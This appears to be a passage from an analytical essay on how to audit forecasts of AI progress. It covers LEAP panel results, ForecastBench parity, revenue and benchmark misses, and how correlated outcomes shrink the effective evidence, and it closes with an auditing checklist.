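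LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. Parity came sooner than most of these dates would suggest, though the question asked when AI would beat superforecasters, not match them.

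The meaning of the ForecastBench result is in some doubt. The superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and the models answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. The institute also tests many AI systems every two weeks, and one panelist pointed out that some system would eventually pass by chance. Good Judgment says in *Not So Fast* that it has not found AI models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that its sample is small. However, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a seasonal Metaculus forecasting contest that ended in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

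LEAP's forecasts of adoption were closer. Most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work at the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. The study that supplied the panelists' starting value later revised it upward by more than the panel's error, so panelists may have predicted the growth in AI use quite well from a starting value that was too low.

### How panelists revised their timelines

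The Wave 8 results, published in June 2026, show that superforecasters' forecasts have moved towards those of experts. On LEAP's ten-level scale of AI's impact by 2040, the gap between the two groups' average forecasts fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level in nine months, because the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as the experts did. The level that superforecasters most often chose as the most likely was "technology of the decade" in the first wave and "technology of the century" in the eighth, when 43% chose it. The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. The public's average forecast hardly changed.

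On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably is 2028, two years before the experts', and their median date for AGI is 2047, three years before the experts'. The panel hadn't answered these questions in earlier waves, so nobody can say how much its dates have changed. But a reader who adjusts all the superforecasters' forecasts towards faster progress because they underestimated AI in 2022 may be correcting for a bias they no longer have.

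Smaller groups can revise more often. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Another member of the project moved his forecast by a similar amount. Their updates are quick and come with reasons, but they cover only two people who work together, so they don't show how views in the field have changed.

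### Counting misses before the deadline

Todd compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself over 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He says someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That is a generous reading, since 18 months is three times the leader's estimate.

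Todd's most striking example comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. The median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, but mathematicians have not yet validated it, and doing so could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

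Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and most of them concern benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where AI has advanced fastest. He openly reports that two of his own five formal forecasts were much too slow, while the other three are within the ranges he gave. But the timing of his comparison also biases the result, because all the panel forecasts he checks, except the one about AI-assisted work, were for dates that had not yet arrived.

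Checking early can reveal forecasts that were too low but not ones that were too high. Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts of record scores for the end of 2026, and five will turn out too low and five too high. By October, AI may already have passed three of the low ones, but nobody can confirm that the five high ones are too high until the year ends. An audit in October would find three underestimates and no overestimates, even though the panel had no bias.

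Revenue forecasts are less open to this objection, because one set has passed its deadline. Epoch AI examined 421 people's forecasts of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a partly outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, but even with a better figure of $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Todd also finds that superforecasters guessed too low for the following year. They expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

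### Forecasts that were too high

The same 421 people expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, but it scored 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems had errors. OpenAI's later audit found faults in a larger share of the benchmark, so the forecasters may have judged AI's programming ability more accurately than the shortfall suggests. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

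On FrontierMath, the median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right. These forecasters were more bullish about AI than most experts. Their success suggests that one-year forecasts of AI benchmarks can be accurate, at least when forecasters know the latest results. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

Some well-known forecasts have already proved too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, counted one success among five settled predictions in September 2026. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe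 company leaders in general. Todd's gentler verdict on these leaders also rests on predictions he selected himself.

A more formal company forecast can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. If it hasn't arrived by then, auditors should count that miss alongside the benchmark forecasts that were too low.

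AI may also be less useful at work than its benchmark scores suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than the forecasts imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Todd, by contrast, reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

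Both could be right, since they measure different things. An expert who expected slow progress on benchmarks and slow change in office work may have been wrong about the benchmarks but right about office work. Todd himself notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and that there hasn't been one.

Older records also look different. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked those forecasts and concluded that the researchers had neither underestimated nor exaggerated progress overall. Judged on that survey alone, AI researchers would look well calibrated.

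### Why 60 outcomes may count as three

When outcomes share causes, a long list of them can hold little information. Suppose a panel has *n* forecast errors of the same typical size, and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n,

where σ² is the variance of a single error. The average of *m* independent errors has a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent outcomes:

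m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 60 outcomes with a correlation of 0.3, this is 60 ÷ (1 + 59 × 0.3) = 3.2.

| Correlation between errors | 30 outcomes count as | 60 outcomes count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 12.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a second year of 30 outcomes adds almost nothing, because the effective number of independent outcomes can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3, however many questions the organisers ask. Asking about different subjects helps much more. If the 60 outcomes came in 12 unrelated groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 only within each group, they would count as about 27 independent outcomes.

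Nobody knows the right correlation for AI milestones, and 0.3 is only an illustration, but there is good reason to think the correlation is well above zero. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey are strongly related, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. Todd traces many of his early errors to the single question of whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. He often forecast a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast trend held. Anyone who did the same would have been too low on mathematics, programming and task length at once.

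When a panel has many forecasters, it can be easy to overlook how few outcomes there are. Some participants in Epoch AI's survey also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. The share of the 906 valid ranges that did so varied by question, from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The average over the questions was 77%, close to the intended 80%, but there were only seven questions, all about the same year. If revenue had grown as the forecasters expected, the average would have been several points higher.

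Auditors can sometimes detect overconfidence before any outcomes are known. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) reports that he asked his readers for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer. On a question about how AI would rank in programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. At least half the ranges were therefore bound to miss, compared with the 10% that calibration allows. A panel could run this check on the day a wave closes.

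### Calling a group biased

Suppose AI progress exceeds a panel's forecasts by an average of 0.6 standard deviations over 60 questions, where one standard deviation is the typical size of a calibrated panel's errors. If the outcomes are independent, the standard error of that average is 0.13, and the panel is almost certainly biased. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.56. The same result is then about one standard error from zero, so it could easily be due to chance.

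Misses in separate periods are better evidence of bias than many misses in one period. A panel that fully learned from forecasting too low for 2025 should be as likely to forecast too high as too low for 2026. The experts were too low on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament and again in LEAP's first year, but even an unbiased panel would be too low in two independent periods about a quarter of the time. Experts have probably tended to underestimate benchmark progress, but the record isn't yet enough to tell whether they still do. Todd says he had corrected his own main errors by the end of 2025 and has been more accurate since.

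Good calibration on other topics does not rule out bias about AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but those in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

### Ranking panelists

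Shared luck matters less when organisers compare two panelists with similar views. If a surprising model leaves both their forecasts ten points too low, the difference between their scores still reflects how well each judged the details.

When one panelist consistently expects fast progress and the other slow, their 60 comparisons amount to about three independent contests. A panelist with no more skill than her opponent has a one in eight chance of winning all three. Among 339 such panelists, we would expect about 42 to have a perfect record, and most of them might share the same view of AI. Choosing them as the panel's best forecasters would in practice mean choosing the people who had expected fast progress.

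The question from the 2022 tournament that might best separate the experts from the superforecasters next is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will score better, but both groups will have been badly wrong. Otherwise, their Brier scores will differ by less than 0.01.

### Trusting short-run winners on long-run questions

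Short-run records have not yet helped to settle disagreements, though LEAP's organisers hope to use them as a guide to long-run forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same on their benchmark forecasts as people who expected this later.

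Neither result proves that short-run skill is irrelevant. If luck determines most of a short-run score, it will hide a real relationship. Suppose lasting skill accounts for only 5% of the variation in panelists' scores and has a correlation of 0.5 with their long-run forecasts. The correlation between their scores and those forecasts would then be about 0.5 × √0.05, or 0.11. With 169 participants, chance alone could easily produce a correlation that large.

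The horizons are also very different. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The advantage is impressive, but 300 days is less than a twentieth of the time from 2026 to 2050. When the tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, we can at least check whether the people who were accurate after three years are also accurate after eight.

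For now, readers can reasonably trust a panelist less if short-run results show that their forecasts were careless or wildly overconfident. But these results are a poor reason to prefer one careful panelist's date for AGI to another's.

### A checklist for auditing a published forecast

- Find the original question. Note the date of the wave, the deadline, and exactly what the number means. The published summary may describe it wrongly, as happened with the scenario forecasts that *Introducing LEAP* later corrected.
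- Check the version of the source. Record any change to a benchmark's tasks or to the starting value that panelists saw, and check whether the outcome itself has changed. Epoch AI raised its result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.
- List every question that was due by the date of the audit, including void ones. If someone else chose the examples, find out what they left out.
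- Score only forecasts whose deadline has passed. Report forecasts that AI has already overtaken in a separate list.
- Look at the ranges as well as the medians. If a panelist gave a 50% range, the truth should fall outside it half the time, so one such miss is not a failure.
- Before any outcomes are known, find the value that falls inside the most panelists' ranges. If even that value is inside too few of them, the panel is overconfident.
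- Compare the panel with a no-change forecast and a simple trend, using only data that was available when the panelists answered.
- Group the outcomes by likely cause, such as a single new model. Calculate the effective number of outcomes for several correlations, for example 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, and see whether the conclusion survives all of them.
- Separate benchmark scores from adoption, revenue and economic effects. A panel may be too low on one and too high on another.
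- When a forecast has changed since an earlier wave, compare only the people who answered both times.
- If the audit names the best forecasters, test them on the next set of questions before giving their long-run forecasts extra weight. The new questions should cover a later period, so that the same surprise doesn't decide both results.
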